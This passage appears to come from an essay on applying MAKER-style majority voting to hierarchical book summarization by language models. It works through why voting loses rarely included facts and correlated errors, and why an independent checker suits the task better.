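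MAKER's success depended on four conditions: the decomposition was given, each step had one exact answer, each step passed on the complete position of the puzzle, and errors were mostly independent. Only the first is easy to meet when summarizing a book, since a program can cut the text into chunks and fix the order of the merges.

A text has no single correct summary. Two calls will almost never produce the same 100 words, so every summary would get one vote and none would take the lead. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two outputs are equivalent, but two good summaries of a chapter can include different facts. A system could instead vote on each fact and keep those that most of the summaries include.

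Voting on which facts to keep would help those that most calls include and make the rest more likely to disappear. If each call independently includes a fact 90% of the time, a vote with a lead of 3 keeps it 99.9% of the time. Over four levels, its chance of survival rises from 66% to 99.5%. If each call includes a fact only 40% of the time, its chance over four levels falls from 2.6% to 0.3%. A clue in chapter 2 that matters only in chapter 30 is likely to be one of the facts that most calls omit.

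Choosing the next move requires only the positions of the 20 disks, whereas a summary deliberately omits most of its source. Taking more votes when merging summaries can't restore a fact that the leaf summaries dropped.

Separate calls are also likely to make the same errors when summarizing. Given only the *Pride and Prejudice* passage about the dance, most calls would probably assume a marriage proposal, as OpenAI's model did, and voting would select that mistaken reading.

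Checking suits summaries better than voting, because a checker can accept or reject an output even when no other output matches it. Aksu shows that a check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by β/α, where β is the chance of accepting a right answer and α is the chance of accepting a wrong one. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 19. If 40% of claims are right before the check, about 93% of those that pass will be right.

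This calculation assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the writer's. A checker that receives the same short passage from *Pride and Prejudice* is likely to make the same error about the marriage proposal, so it needs more of the source text than the leaf call had.
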